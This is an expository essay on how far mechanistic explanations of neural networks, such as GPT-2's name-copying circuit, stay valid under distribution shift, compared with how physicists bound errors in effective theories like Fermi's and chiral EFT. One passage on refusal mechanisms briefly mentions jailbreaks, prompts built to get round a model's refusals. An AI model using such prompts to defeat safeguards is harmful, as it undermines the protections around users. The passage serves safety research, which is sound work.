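# Domains of Validity for Mechanistic Explanations of Neural Networks under Distribution Shift

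## What a mechanistic explanation claims, and for which inputs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network passes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the weights in that arithmetic until the outputs are good, so no programmer writes the finished procedure. Someone can read every weight in a language model and still not know why it picked one word over another. Researchers therefore look for a mechanistic explanation, which is a shorter account of which internal parts produce a behaviour, and how. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require this explanation to be causal and also falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could prove it wrong.

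Researchers test a mechanistic explanation on a limited set of inputs, often sentences built from a few templates, but people then want to apply it to other inputs. For example, a safety team that finds the parts of a chatbot responsible for its refusals will want to know whether those parts still matter when a user phrases a harmful request in a way nobody tested. Physicists have long published effective theories, which deliberately leave out fine detail, with a statement of where they hold and how wrong they may be. Similarly, an explanation of a neural network has a domain of validity, which is the set of inputs on which it predicts a named quantity within a stated tolerance, under stated test conditions.

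### Looking inside a network

Given the words "When Ana and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, nearly always favours "Ana" over "Tom". Each of its 144 attention heads, the units that carry information from one word to another, computes lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is claimed to carry out a behaviour. In 2023 Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for this task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) call it the most studied circuit in any language model in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Some of the heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "Tom", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

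Researchers test whether a head belongs in the circuit by changing its activation. Ablation removes the activation, for instance by setting it to zero or to an average. Patching replaces it with the value it had on another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes patching as three runs: one on the original sentence, one on an altered sentence (here, with three different names, so that none repeats), and one in which a single component takes its activation from the other run. If "Ana" loses its lead in the third run, the component mattered to the prediction.

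It is harder to tell from an ablation what the component was doing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from birdsong. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch stops the song at once, but permanent damage to the same region disrupts it only temporarily. The sudden silencing had also disturbed regions downstream. Similarly, when an attention head in a language model is ablated, later components partly compensate for it, to a degree that varies with the input.

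Two further tools read activations and need not change them. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations, such as whether a film review is positive. A good score shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it; Hu and colleagues cite models that encode grammatical properties their task never required. A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. One direction might be active mainly on legal text. The dictionary is learned from particular data, and *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that explanations based on such dictionaries generally match the network's computation less faithfully on data from other sources.

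Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to train or test something and the inputs it is later applied to, as when a probe trained on film reviews is run on medical notes. *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (2026) reports a small, clean case of how a shift can affect an explanation. The network solves Burgers' equation, a standard equation of fluid flow, and was trained on times from 0 to 1. Over 100 perturbed trials, the tool most often matched the fluid's viscosity to a late layer (69 trials). For times from 1 to 2, it most often picked the first hidden layer instead (73 trials), although the network had not changed. Even for times late in the training range, only two of seven physical quantities kept their usual layer, so the edge of an explanation's domain need not coincide with the edge of the training data.

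### Writing the domain down

Let $N(x)$ be the network's output on input $x$, and $E(x)$ the output that the explanation predicts. With a distance $d$ between the two and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the domain of validity is

$$D_\varepsilon = \{\,x : d(N(x), E(x)) \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

An arithmetic example from *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the formula. The example amounts to predicting the last digit of a sum by adding the last digits of the two numbers. For 21 and 34 the prediction is 5, which is right. For 17 and 25 it is 12, but the last digit is 2. The prediction is exact when the last digits add up to less than 10 and off by 10 otherwise. At any tolerance below 10, the domain is therefore the pairs that need no carry, which make up 55 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. At a tolerance of 10, the domain includes every pair. Geiger and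 colleagues report an average error of 4.5, although the error for any given pair is either 0 or 10.

Matching outputs are too little to ask of an explanation that is about parts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) requires an explanation and a system to agree on hypothetical statements as well as factual ones: what would happen if someone changed this part? Write $N_i(x)$ for the network's output after an intervention $i$ on its insides, and $E_i(x)$ for the prediction after the corresponding change to the explanation. An input then belongs to the domain only if

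$$d(N_i(x), E_i(x)) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in a stated set } I.$$

Geiger and colleagues have a graded version of this requirement, in which a researcher must name a distance, a probability distribution over the expected interventions, a statistic such as the average, and a cutoff. If any of these is missing, the claim has no definite content, as the experiments on circuits show fairly clearly.

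A circuit's measured performance, and which connections it must include, depend on the intervention used to test it. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by ablating the heads outside it, and the circuit recovered 87% of the gap between the network's scores for the right and wrong names. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full network does. They also examined a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program rather than trained, that reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. The network uses one of its connections only for the positions of the characters, which never differ between inputs. Patching that connection from another input therefore changes nothing, so a correct circuit for that test can leave it out, but setting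 it to zero removes the positions, so a correct circuit for that test must include it.

Makou and colleagues found an even larger effect from the choice of which connections to keep when evaluating a circuit. Some researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, while others keep only the connections that the search selected. Switching between the two changed apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, common interventions also often push activations away from the values a network produces without intervention. An ablation experiment can therefore be a small distribution shift itself, although some of these departures are harmless.

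An average is taken over a particular distribution of inputs, so a good average doesn't show which inputs the explanation is reliable for. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared three published circuits with their full networks, using a million pairs of clean and altered inputs for each circuit. It measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

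| Circuit's task | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming who receives an object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Next argument in Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| A year later than a given year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The first circuit did worst on ordinary sentences, many of them about a kiss or a necklace. The third circuit's most likely answer matched the network's even on its ten worst inputs. Whether those ten inputs fall within its domain depends on whether the circuit is meant to reproduce the network's top answer or its whole output distribution.

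Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many samples this sort of guarantee needs. With only 1,282 independent draws, the sample's 96th percentile is an upper bound on the true 95th percentile with 95% probability. This bounds only a percentile, and only for inputs from the same source as the sample, so a claim about every input needs a different kind of argument.

### Who or what is wrong?

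On a new input, the network may give a wrong answer, the explanation may be wrong about the network, or a person may reason badly from the explanation. The first two are easy to confuse because a wrong answer can make the explanation look wrong too. But if the explanation predicts that answer, it describes the network's behavior on that input correctly.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, distinguished matching the network from giving the correct answer by scoring circuits against the network's actual choice, right or wrong. GPT-2 small picked the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Wang and colleagues' circuit gave the network's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the network got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. There are only two candidate names, so the circuit gave the correct one on the other 84.8% of errors. Because errors are so rare,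 the circuit still agreed with the network on nearly 99% of all prompts. The automatically discovered circuits in the same test matched the network on 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors.

Near-ties may explain part of this gap. Errors tend to occur when a network's scores for the candidates are close, and a small inaccuracy in a circuit can then flip the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with equally close correct answers. The gap shrank considerably on several multiple-choice science tests, but it persisted for every circuit on the names task. They also restored much of the missing behaviour by adding 63 head-and-position entries to Wang and colleagues' circuit. In a fresh test set, this raised the circuit's agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 errors that the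 original had missed. In 107 of these, feeding it the word "snack" instead of the original gift restored the correct name. These results, like the examples with kisses and necklaces two years earlier, indicate that what Tom gives affects whom the network names, an effect the original explanation did not include.

A monitor that checks only for wrong answers would miss this kind of failure whenever the network answers correctly for reasons the explanation doesn't cover.

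The third kind of trouble arises when an explanation holds but a conclusion drawn from it doesn't. Makou and colleagues gave five language models a copying task (after A B C D … A B C, produce D), varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits predicted behaviour, and those for rare and common words had different connections, but it would be a mistake to infer that the models copy rare words by a special mechanism, at least at this level of detail. Circuits found for words of one frequency also worked on words of other frequencies, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared across most of the frequency bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Repeating the search on words of the same frequency also gave different circuits each time. The experiment did not examine word positions or features inside a component.

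### Two inputs that always match

The hardest case is one where no available test reveals a fault. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, constructs an example. A network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. It copies $x_1$ to an intermediate variable $x_3$, then copies $x_3$ to the output $x_5$. The input $x_2$ has no effect on the output. In the test data the two inputs are always equal, so the only cases are (0,0) and (1,1).

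Suppose a researcher proposes that the network copies $x_2$ to $x_3$ and then to the output. This explanation correctly predicts 0 on (0,0) and 1 on (1,1). Intervening on the middle of the network doesn't reveal the error either. If $x_3$ is forced to 1 on the input (0,0), the network and the explanation both give 1. The explanation therefore satisfies the formal definition that the post uses, although it identifies the wrong cause. The error appears only on an input such as (1,0), where the network outputs 1 and the explanation predicts 0.

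One reply to the post saw this as a general fact about finite data, since for any explanation and any finite set of test inputs, one can construct another network that behaves identically on all of them and differently on one more. The post's author agreed and was not surprised. A further comment argued that networks often learn mechanisms that work for typical inputs but can fail on contrived ones, so explanations of typical behaviour are worth having, but each should state the conditions under which it holds. For the explanation in the post, the comment gave that condition as $x_1 = x_2$.

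The author objected that the condition is enough to make the predictions correct but does not make the explanation a good account of the mechanism, even on the inputs that satisfy it. We look inside a network to learn what it does and to predict new cases from that.

Both sides have a point, but the definition of domain of validity above supports the comment because it concerns prediction. Once we add the condition that the two inputs are equal, the explanation is true, and it is useful because users then know not to rely on it when the inputs differ. It would still mislead an engineer who wanted to change the output by cutting the path from $x_2$. Adding the condition also requires someone to notice that the inputs match. That is easy with two binary variables, but in a million English sentences, many properties may be correlated without anyone having listed them.

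### Naming what the evidence can settle

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) offer a vocabulary for this problem, taken from causal inference. They argue that an interpretability claim should name its estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question), its intervention class (the manipulations needed to estimate that quantity) and its equivalence class (the set of explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish). In the puzzle, "the network uses $x_1$" and "the network uses $x_2$" stay in one equivalence class until someone tests an input where they differ. Their example is a pair of iron filings, one magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

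They sort questions by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Their worked example is a language model's refusal to help with a harmful request.

The weakest claim is that refusal can be decoded from a layer's activations. To test it, a researcher labels prompts by whether the model refused and checks whether the activations predict the label. A positive result doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that drives both the activations and the refusal.

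To test a stronger claim, the researcher replaces the activations with a fixed value and compares refusal rates. If the rate changes, intervening on these activations affects refusal under the tested conditions. The result does not show that these activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect holds for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

The top rung concerns a single event, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that worked. Joshi and colleagues consider this difficult because one must specify what else stays fixed while the activation changes, even though a network, unlike a patient, can be run again on the same prompt. Even a good answer covers only one run, and extending it to other inputs requires a structural model of how the parts depend on one another. So no rung by itself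 lets a safety team extend an explanation to jailbreaks nobody has tried.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This estimate is tentative because the coding relied on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use out of habit without meaning anything causal.

Some researchers doubt that any of this is necessary. Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach in which researchers choose a measurable task that stands in for the real goal and judge interpretability by whether it helps with that task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the stand-in task is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also produce success there but fail on the real goal. Their reply seems logically right, and it raises the same problem as the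 equal-variables puzzle. It is less clear whether the extra discipline helps in practice. Joshi and colleagues expect their framework to indicate which distribution shifts will break an explanation, but they leave it to future work to test this by predicting failures before they occur.

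## How nuclear and particle physicists bound an effective theory

An effective theory in physics usually holds up to some scale of energy or distance, and its error grows as calculations approach that scale. Physicists now know the more detailed theory behind the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, so they can check the effective theory's limits with a short calculation. For the forces inside atomic nuclei, calculations from the more detailed theory are so difficult that physicists estimate the limits from the effective theory's own results.

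### Fermi's theory of the weak force

In 1934 Enrico Fermi proposed a theory of beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron and an antineutrino. In his theory all four particles meet at a single point. In the modern electroweak theory, a particle called the W boson carries the force across a very short distance. The W has a mass of about 80.4 GeV, roughly 86 times that of a proton. (The GeV, a billion electronvolts, is a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for mass and momentum.)

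The W contributes a factor to the electroweak calculation, its propagator, which depends on the momentum $q$ that the W carries. When $q$ is small compared with the mass $M_W$, the factor is nearly constant. *Anomalous Gauge Boson Interactions* writes it as a series, which apart from an overall minus sign is

$$\frac{1}{M_W^2 - q^2} = \frac{1}{M_W^2}\left(1 + \frac{q^2}{M_W^2} + \frac{q^4}{M_W^4} + \cdots\right).$$

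Fermi's theory keeps only the leading term, 1. According to *Effective Field Theory*, the remaining terms correspond to more complicated interactions that would correct the theory's predictions. The first omitted term, $q^2/M_W^2$, is 25/6,464, or about 0.4%, at $q$ = 5 GeV and 1,600/6,464, or about 25%, at $q$ = 40 GeV.

This series is simple enough to sum, so we can compare the estimate with the full answer. At 40 GeV, Fermi's value for the factor is 25% below the electroweak value, which matches the estimate from the first omitted term. Keeping one more term reduces the shortfall to 6%, and keeping two more reduces it to 1.5%. At 100 GeV, adding terms increases the error, because each term is about one and a half times the size of the one before. The W mass is therefore the theory's breakdown scale, the scale at which its expansion stops converging.

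A physicist who can tolerate a 1% error in the factor can use the theory only up to about 8 GeV, and a tolerance of 10% raises that limit to about 25 GeV. The decay of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, is well within both limits. It releases at most 0.106 GeV, so the omitted term is less than two parts in a million.

Fermi's theory also needs a number for the strength of the interaction, the Fermi constant $G_F$. Physicists set it by matching, which means choosing an effective theory's constants so that it agrees with a finer theory, or with data, where both apply. Matching to the electroweak theory gives

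$$\frac{G_F}{\sqrt 2} = \frac{g^2}{8M_W^2},$$

where $g$ is the strength with which the W couples to other particles. Someone who has never heard of the W can match to data instead, for example to the muon's lifetime, which *Effective Field Theories* lists among the quantities that Fermi's theory can predict. The modern value of $G_F$, given in *Neutrino Physics*, is about $1.166 \times 10^{-5}$ per GeV squared.

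Matching $G_F$ to data fixes only the ratio of $g$ to $M_W$. The actual coupling $g$ is about 0.65. If it were 0.1, a W mass of only 12 GeV would give the same $G_F$. Muon decay would look almost the same, but at 5 GeV the first omitted term would be about 16% instead of 0.4%. Good agreement at very low energy therefore doesn't show how high in energy the theory stays accurate. Finding that limit requires either the finer theory or measurements precise enough to show the first deviations.

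### A breakdown signal that comes too late

Fermi's theory does have a breakdown signal that requires no knowledge of the W. The calculated probability that two particles scatter grows with their energy, and eventually it exceeds one. The energy at which this happens is easy to work out. For collisions without angular momentum, the scattering amplitude, whose square gives the probability, has size $G_F s/(\pi\sqrt2)$, where $s$ is the square of the total energy. Setting the amplitude to one gives

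$$\sqrt{s} = \sqrt{\frac{\pi\sqrt2}{G_F}} \approx 617\ \text{GeV}.$$

Published figures differ from this one mainly because they use different conventions. *Lepton Flavor Violating Radion Decays in the Randall-Sundrum Scenario* (2008), a thesis, gives 300 GeV, but this is the momentum of each of the two particles, so the total is about 600 GeV. *Neutrino Physics* uses a looser bound and gets about 500 GeV per particle. If the amplitude is defined to be half as large, it reaches one at about 870 GeV, and the stricter limit of one half brings the figure back to about 620 GeV. *Theoretical and Experimental Constraints in the $\mu$--$\tau$ Four-Lepton Sector of the SMEFT* (2026) applies this stricter limit to possible new interactions between leptons.

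All of these energies are far above the W mass. For a W carrying 617 GeV of momentum, Fermi's interaction is too strong by a factor of about 60. Collisions at around 80 GeV can already produce an actual W, a particle that Fermi's theory does not contain.

The signal comes late because the coupling is weak. Substituting the matching condition into the formula above gives $\sqrt{s} = \sqrt{8\pi}\,M_W/g$, which is 7.7 times the W mass when $g$ is 0.65. In the imaginary world with a 12 GeV W, the signal would still come at 617 GeV, about fifty times the W mass, because it depends only on $G_F$. The signal therefore gives at best an upper limit on the energy at which the theory fails. The 2008 thesis concludes from its own figure that Fermi's theory is an effective theory up to 300 GeV per particle, which is far too high a limit for accurate predictions.

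There is also some doubt about what the signal indicates. *Fundamentals of electroweak theory* (2022) points out that an exact calculation would have to conserve probability, so the excess is an artefact of stopping at the lowest order. *High-energy behaviour of Fermi theory* (2025) sums corrections of all orders and finds that in some cases the amplitude then decreases with energy, which removes the problem. But the improved calculation would still omit the W boson, and a theory that meets the minimum requirement of keeping probabilities below one can still predict the wrong probabilities.

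### A series for nuclear forces

Quantum chromodynamics describes the quarks that make up protons and neutrons, which are together called nucleons. To describe nuclei, physicists usually use effective theories of the nucleons themselves. Chiral effective field theory includes nucleons and the pion, the lightest particle they exchange, with a mass of about 138 MeV. It leaves out heavier particles such as the rho meson, at about 770 MeV. Pionless effective field theory also leaves out the pion, so nucleons in this theory interact only on contact.

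Furnstahl, Klco and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying truncation errors in effective field theory*, write a measurable quantity $X$ as

$$X = X_{\text{ref}} \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} c_n Q^n, \qquad Q = \frac{p}{\Lambda_b}.$$

Here $X_{\text{ref}}$ is the quantity's typical size, $p$ is the momentum involved and $\Lambda_b$ is the breakdown scale. The coefficients $c_n$ are dimensionless. If the theory works as intended, they stay around one, so each term is smaller than the last by roughly a factor of $Q$. The truncation error is the sum of the terms that a calculation leaves out.

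Suppose that $\Lambda_b$ is 600 MeV. A momentum of 200 MeV then gives $Q = 1/3$, and a momentum of 500 MeV gives $Q = 5/6$. In chiral theory a symmetry removes the term with a single $Q$, so the successive orders of calculation stop at $Q^0$, $Q^2$, $Q^3$ and so on. With a coefficient of one, the first omitted term has these sizes:

| Calculation stops at | First omitted term | Size at Q = 1/3 | Size at Q = 5/6 |
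|---|---|---|---|
| $Q^0$ | $Q^2$ | 11% | 69% |
| $Q^3$ | $Q^4$ | 1.2% | 48% |
| $Q^5$ | $Q^6$ | 0.14% | 33% |

An energy of 500 MeV is still below the theory's breakdown scale, but the theory is of little practical use there. Getting the first omitted term below 1% requires calculating up to $Q^{25}$, compared with $Q^4$ at 200 MeV. The first omitted term also becomes a poor estimate of the whole truncation error. If the coefficients of all the omitted terms equal one, those terms add up to 1.5 times the first omitted term at 200 MeV, where $Q$ is 1/3, and six times the first omitted term at 500 MeV, where $Q$ is 5/6.

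### Estimating the error from the orders already calculated

Nobody knows the coefficients of the omitted terms, but the ones already calculated give some idea of their size. Furnstahl and colleagues use Bayesian statistics, which starts from a stated expectation (a prior) and updates it with evidence. In their simplest version, all the coefficients come from one distribution with an unknown maximum size. If $n$ coefficients are known and the largest has size $\bar c$, the next one will be no larger than $\bar c$ with probability $n/(n+1)$. This is because each of the $n+1$ coefficients is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one exceeds all the others with probability $1/(n+1)$.

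If the coefficients of $Q^0$, $Q^1$ and $Q^2$ are known and all have size one, and $Q = 1/3$, the next term has a 75% probability of being smaller than $Q^3$, or 3.7%. The formula of Furnstahl and colleagues gives a 68% interval of ±3.4% and a 95% interval of ±6.3%. Intervals are much wider when fewer coefficients are known. With only one, the 95% interval is $\pm 10\bar c$ times the next power of $Q$.

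Priors are controversial because they let personal judgment affect the result. Furnstahl and colleagues reply that physicists were already making these judgments without stating them, and that a written prior can at least be tested and changed. In their examples, the choice of prior also mattered less at higher orders. Narrowing the permitted range for $\bar c$ changed the 95% interval by up to 20% at second order and made no noticeable difference from third order onwards.

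With few coefficients, the method can by chance give a badly wrong error interval. Melendez, Wesolowski and Furnstahl (2018), in *Bayesian truncation errors in chiral effective field theory*, applied it to collisions between neutrons and protons. At one low order, the interval shrank to zero near 200 MeV because the only available coefficient passed through zero there. They got more plausible intervals by requiring $\bar c$ to be at least 0.25.

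### Inferring the breakdown scale

So far the breakdown scale has been an input, but physicists can also estimate it from the corrections, because a wrong scale makes the coefficients grow or shrink from one order to the next. Suppose that at a momentum of 200 MeV the successive corrections to some quantity are 1/9, 1/27 and 1/81. With a breakdown scale of 600 MeV, the coefficients are 1, 1 and 1. With 1,200 MeV they are 4, 8 and 16, and with 300 MeV they are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The Bayesian calculation gives the highest probability to the scales at which the coefficients are about the same size.

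Chiral theory is usually taken to break down at 600 MeV. Epelbaum, Krebs and Meißner assumed this value for the better-behaved of their nuclear potentials (formulas for the force between two nucleons) after roughly checking how the errors grew with energy. Melendez and colleagues then inferred the breakdown scale from the pattern of corrections. The overall scattering rate and its dependence on angle were both consistent with 600 MeV, but measurements involving the particles' spins favoured a higher value. *Order-by-order uncertainties of nucleon-nucleon Wolfenstein amplitudes in chiral effective field theory* (McClung, Elster and Phillips, 2025) found 750 to 800 MeV on average from the five amplitudes that describe a collision between two nucleons.

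Physicists expected pionless theory to break down near the pion mass, since the pion is the lightest particle the theory omits. Ekström and Platter (2024), in *Quantifying the breakdown scale of pionless effective field theory*, calculated neutron-proton scattering at three successive orders and three energies. Their median estimate of the breakdown scale was 1.4 pion masses, with a 68% interval from 0.96 to 1.69. In *The breakdown scale of pionless effective field theory in the three-nucleon sector* (2025), they used scattering of a neutron off a deuteron (a proton and a neutron bound together) and obtained a lower value, around 100 MeV. Combining both sets of results gave a median of 135 MeV, very close to the pion mass. However, the combination assumes the two sets are independent, and the close match partly reflects averaging a high estimate with a low one.

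One theory can have different breakdown scales for different quantities. In *Inferring the breakdown scales of the chiral expansions for $g_A$ and $m_N$*, Ekström, Phillips and colleagues (2025) used chiral theory to predict how two properties of a single nucleon would change if the pion were heavier. Such predictions matter because computer simulations of quarks often use pions that are too heavy. The expansion for the nucleon's mass broke down at a pion mass of about 490 MeV, and the expansion for its axial coupling, which governs beta decay, broke down at about 230 MeV. The likely cause is the theory's omission of the Delta, an excited state only about 290 MeV above the nucleon. The axial coupling is much more sensitive to this omission than the mass is.

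| Theory | Quantity | Estimated scale (MeV) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiral | Neutron-proton scattering rates | about 600 | Melendez and colleagues |
| Chiral | Scattering amplitudes | 750–800 | McClung and colleagues |
| Chiral | Nucleon mass | about 490 | Ekström and colleagues |
| Chiral | Axial coupling | about 230 | Ekström and colleagues |
| Pionless | Neutron-proton scattering | about 190 | Ekström and Platter |
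| Pionless | Neutron-deuteron scattering | about 100 | Ekström and Platter |

The real pion mass is 139 MeV, so $Q$ is about 0.28 for the nucleon's mass and 0.6 for the axial coupling. A single domain of validity for the whole theory would be too narrow for the mass or too wide for the axial coupling. This is a good reason to define a domain for a named quantity, as the previous section does.

An inferred scale can also differ from the scale at which the expansion actually breaks down. Hassanzadeh, Hoferichter and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalness scale inference in chiral perturbation theory and chiral logarithms*, note that, strictly speaking, the method finds the scale at which the coefficients look natural, meaning close to one. They applied it to pions and found scales from roughly 350 to 900 MeV, depending on the quantity. For most quantities, the expansion did break down near the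 inferred scale. For one measure of how two slow pions scatter, the method gave a scale of about 765 MeV under one set of assumptions, but at a pion mass of that size the second correction was already almost four times the leading term. That correction was the sum of several contributions, which were each of natural size but all had the same sign.

### Do the intervals cover the next result?

The error intervals are predictions, so physicists can check them. About 68% of a sound method's 68% intervals should contain the result of the next-order calculation. Melendez and colleagues used quantities whose next-order results were already available, computed intervals from the lower orders alone, and counted how many contained the next-order result. They did this for percentages from 0 to 100, because a method could be right about its 68% intervals and wrong about its 95% intervals.

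For the total neutron-proton scattering rate at 17 energies, the intervals' success rates matched the stated percentages to within sampling error, given a breakdown scale of 600 MeV. Results for other quantities were more mixed. For scattering at particular angles, the intervals at one order consistently underestimated the next correction, and for two of the spin measurements the intervals tended to be too wide. Ekström and Platter checked their pionless intervals at 15 energies and found them also consistent with the stated percentages, though somewhat narrow at low percentages and wide at high ones.

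These tests are fairly weak. Even if the true success rate is exactly 68%, anything from 8 to 12 successes out of 15 would be unremarkable. The results at neighbouring energies are also nearly the same. Melendez and colleagues estimated that energies need to be 70 to 80 MeV apart to count as independent, which leaves about five independent points among their 17. *Quantifying Correlated Truncation Errors in Effective Field Theory* (Melendez, Furnstahl and colleagues, 2019) accounts for this correlation by treating each coefficient as a smooth random curve and estimating from the calculations how far apart two points must be to carry separate information.

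A larger limitation is that the check compares one order of a theory with the next, and both could be wrong. Melendez and colleagues (2018) therefore also compared the intervals with an analysis of experimental data, and on average the intervals were consistent with it. This is only partly reassuring, because Epelbaum and colleagues had fitted their potentials to that same analysis.

### Cutoffs and regulators

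Nuclear calculations include sums over all possible momenta, even those far beyond the breakdown scale, and some of these sums are infinite. Physicists make them finite with a regulator, which suppresses contributions from above a chosen momentum called the cutoff. The word can cause confusion because it also has a more general meaning, the scale beyond which a description leaves out detail. *Scattering Observables from Few-Body Densities and Application in Light Nuclei* (2026) distinguishes the breakdown scale, set by the lightest omitted particle, from the regulator's cutoff, which has no physical meaning.

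Physicists often estimate the error from truncation by varying the cutoff, or a similar scale, and seeing how much the answer changes. The answer from a complete calculation would not depend on that scale, so any dependence that remains must come from the truncation. Furnstahl and colleagues note that this estimate has no straightforward statistical meaning, though in quantum chromodynamics it seems to agree quite well with the Bayesian estimate.

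The error estimate from varying an arbitrary scale, such as a cutoff, can also be much too small. With one of the two regularisation methods Ekström and Platter used in 2024, the two-nucleon result doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale at any order. Varying that scale would give an error estimate of zero, even though the higher-order corrections are still missing. Similarly, the lowest-order version of Fermi's theory has no cutoff to vary, but it is off by 25% at 40 GeV.

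A poorly chosen regulator can itself make the corrections irregular. Epelbaum, Krebs and Meißner built several versions of their potential, each with a regulator that acts below a different distance, from 0.8 to 1.2 femtometres (a femtometre is a little more than the radius of a proton). At 0.9 femtometres the corrections shrink in an orderly way. At 1.1 and 1.2 the regulator also suppresses much of the pion's effect, which chiral theory is supposed to include. Other terms in the series have to make up for it, and the corrections then alternate between large and small.

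For these two versions, Epelbaum and colleagues lowered the assumed breakdown scale to 500 and 400 MeV. Melendez and colleagues found that most of their estimates for the 1.2 femtometre version were lower still, and some were low enough to make $Q$ greater than one, where the series should not converge. The error intervals were too wide at some orders and too narrow at others. Averaging over all the orders could hide this, because the two faults partly cancel. Chiral theory omits the same physics in every version, so the early breakdown came from the regulator.

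In recent work, the estimated breakdown scale still depends on the choice of potential. *Bayesian analysis of proton-proton fusion in chiral effective field theory* (2026) obtained values from below 500 MeV to about the mass of the rho meson, and adopted an average of 550 MeV. A bad regulator can raise the estimate as well as lower it. In Ekström and Platter's pionless calculation, reducing the cutoff below about 300 MeV raised the inferred breakdown scale, which would make the theory look more widely applicable than it is.

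Disagreement between orders can be useful, however. Bub, Piarulli and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian analysis of nucleon-nucleon scattering data in pionless effective field theory*, tried a different rule for assigning terms to orders. The 95% interval for the breakdown scale was 50 to 63 MeV at one order and 72 to 89 MeV at a higher one. Since the intervals do not overlap, they concluded that the rule gives inconsistent results.

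### What the method needs

The method first requires an ordering variable, a number such as $q^2/M_W^2$ or $Q$ that a physicist can work out before the full calculation and that increases with the expected error. Choosing it takes care even in nuclear physics. Chiral theory has two small quantities, the momentum and the pion mass, and Melendez and colleagues essentially used whichever was larger. When they tried the momentum alone, the coefficients became very large at low energies. Where the two quantities are about equal, the highest-order coefficients were still too large, and the team had no model for this region.

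The circuits in the previous section have no such variable. Nothing identified the sentences about kisses and necklaces as difficult until a large search found them. Interpretability researchers do have one advantage over nuclear physicists, since they can run the full network on any input they have and measure the explanation's error directly. But they have no way to estimate the error for inputs they have not yet seen.

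The coefficients also have to be of natural size. If the first omitted coefficient were 50 instead of one, the 1.2% error in the table above would be about 60%. Melendez and colleagues said in 2019 that they had no general proof that the coefficients are of natural size, and that physicists must check this in every application. A few orders may not be enough for that check. In an artificial example, Melendez and colleagues drew the coefficients at random from a well-behaved distribution, and the third correction was still often larger than the second. The equivalent worry for a neural network is that a component has almost no effect on the test inputs but a large effect on others.

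Finally, an effective theory requires a gap between the scale of the process it describes and the scale of whatever it leaves out. Fermi's theory works so well for muon decay because the muon's mass is about 760 times smaller than the W's. The chiral expansion of the axial coupling works poorly because the Delta is so close in mass to the nucleon. Whether neural networks have such gaps is an open question, and it is important for proposals to apply renormalisation, the physicists' way of tracking how a description changes with scale, to networks.

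## The proposal to carry renormalisation over to neural networks

A group of physicists and AI safety researchers hope to find gaps in scale inside neural networks, like the gap in mass between the muon and the W boson. Their research agenda, scale-aware interpretability, borrows its methods from renormalisation and appeared in February 2026 after about a year of blog posts. If the proposal worked, an explanation of a network would come with a stated resolution and a limit on how much the discarded detail could matter.

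### Coarse-graining and rescaling

Renormalisation repeats two steps. Coarse-graining replaces many fine variables with fewer coarse ones. Rescaling then changes the units so that the new description can be compared with the old one.

A list of independent random numbers gives a small example. Adding the numbers in pairs is the coarse-graining, and dividing each sum by $\sqrt2$ is the rescaling. The new list is half as long and has the same variance, but its mean is $\sqrt2$ times larger and its skewness (a measure of how lopsided the distribution is) is $\sqrt2$ times smaller. After ten rounds, each number combines 1,024 of the originals, the mean is 32 times larger and the skewness is 32 times smaller.

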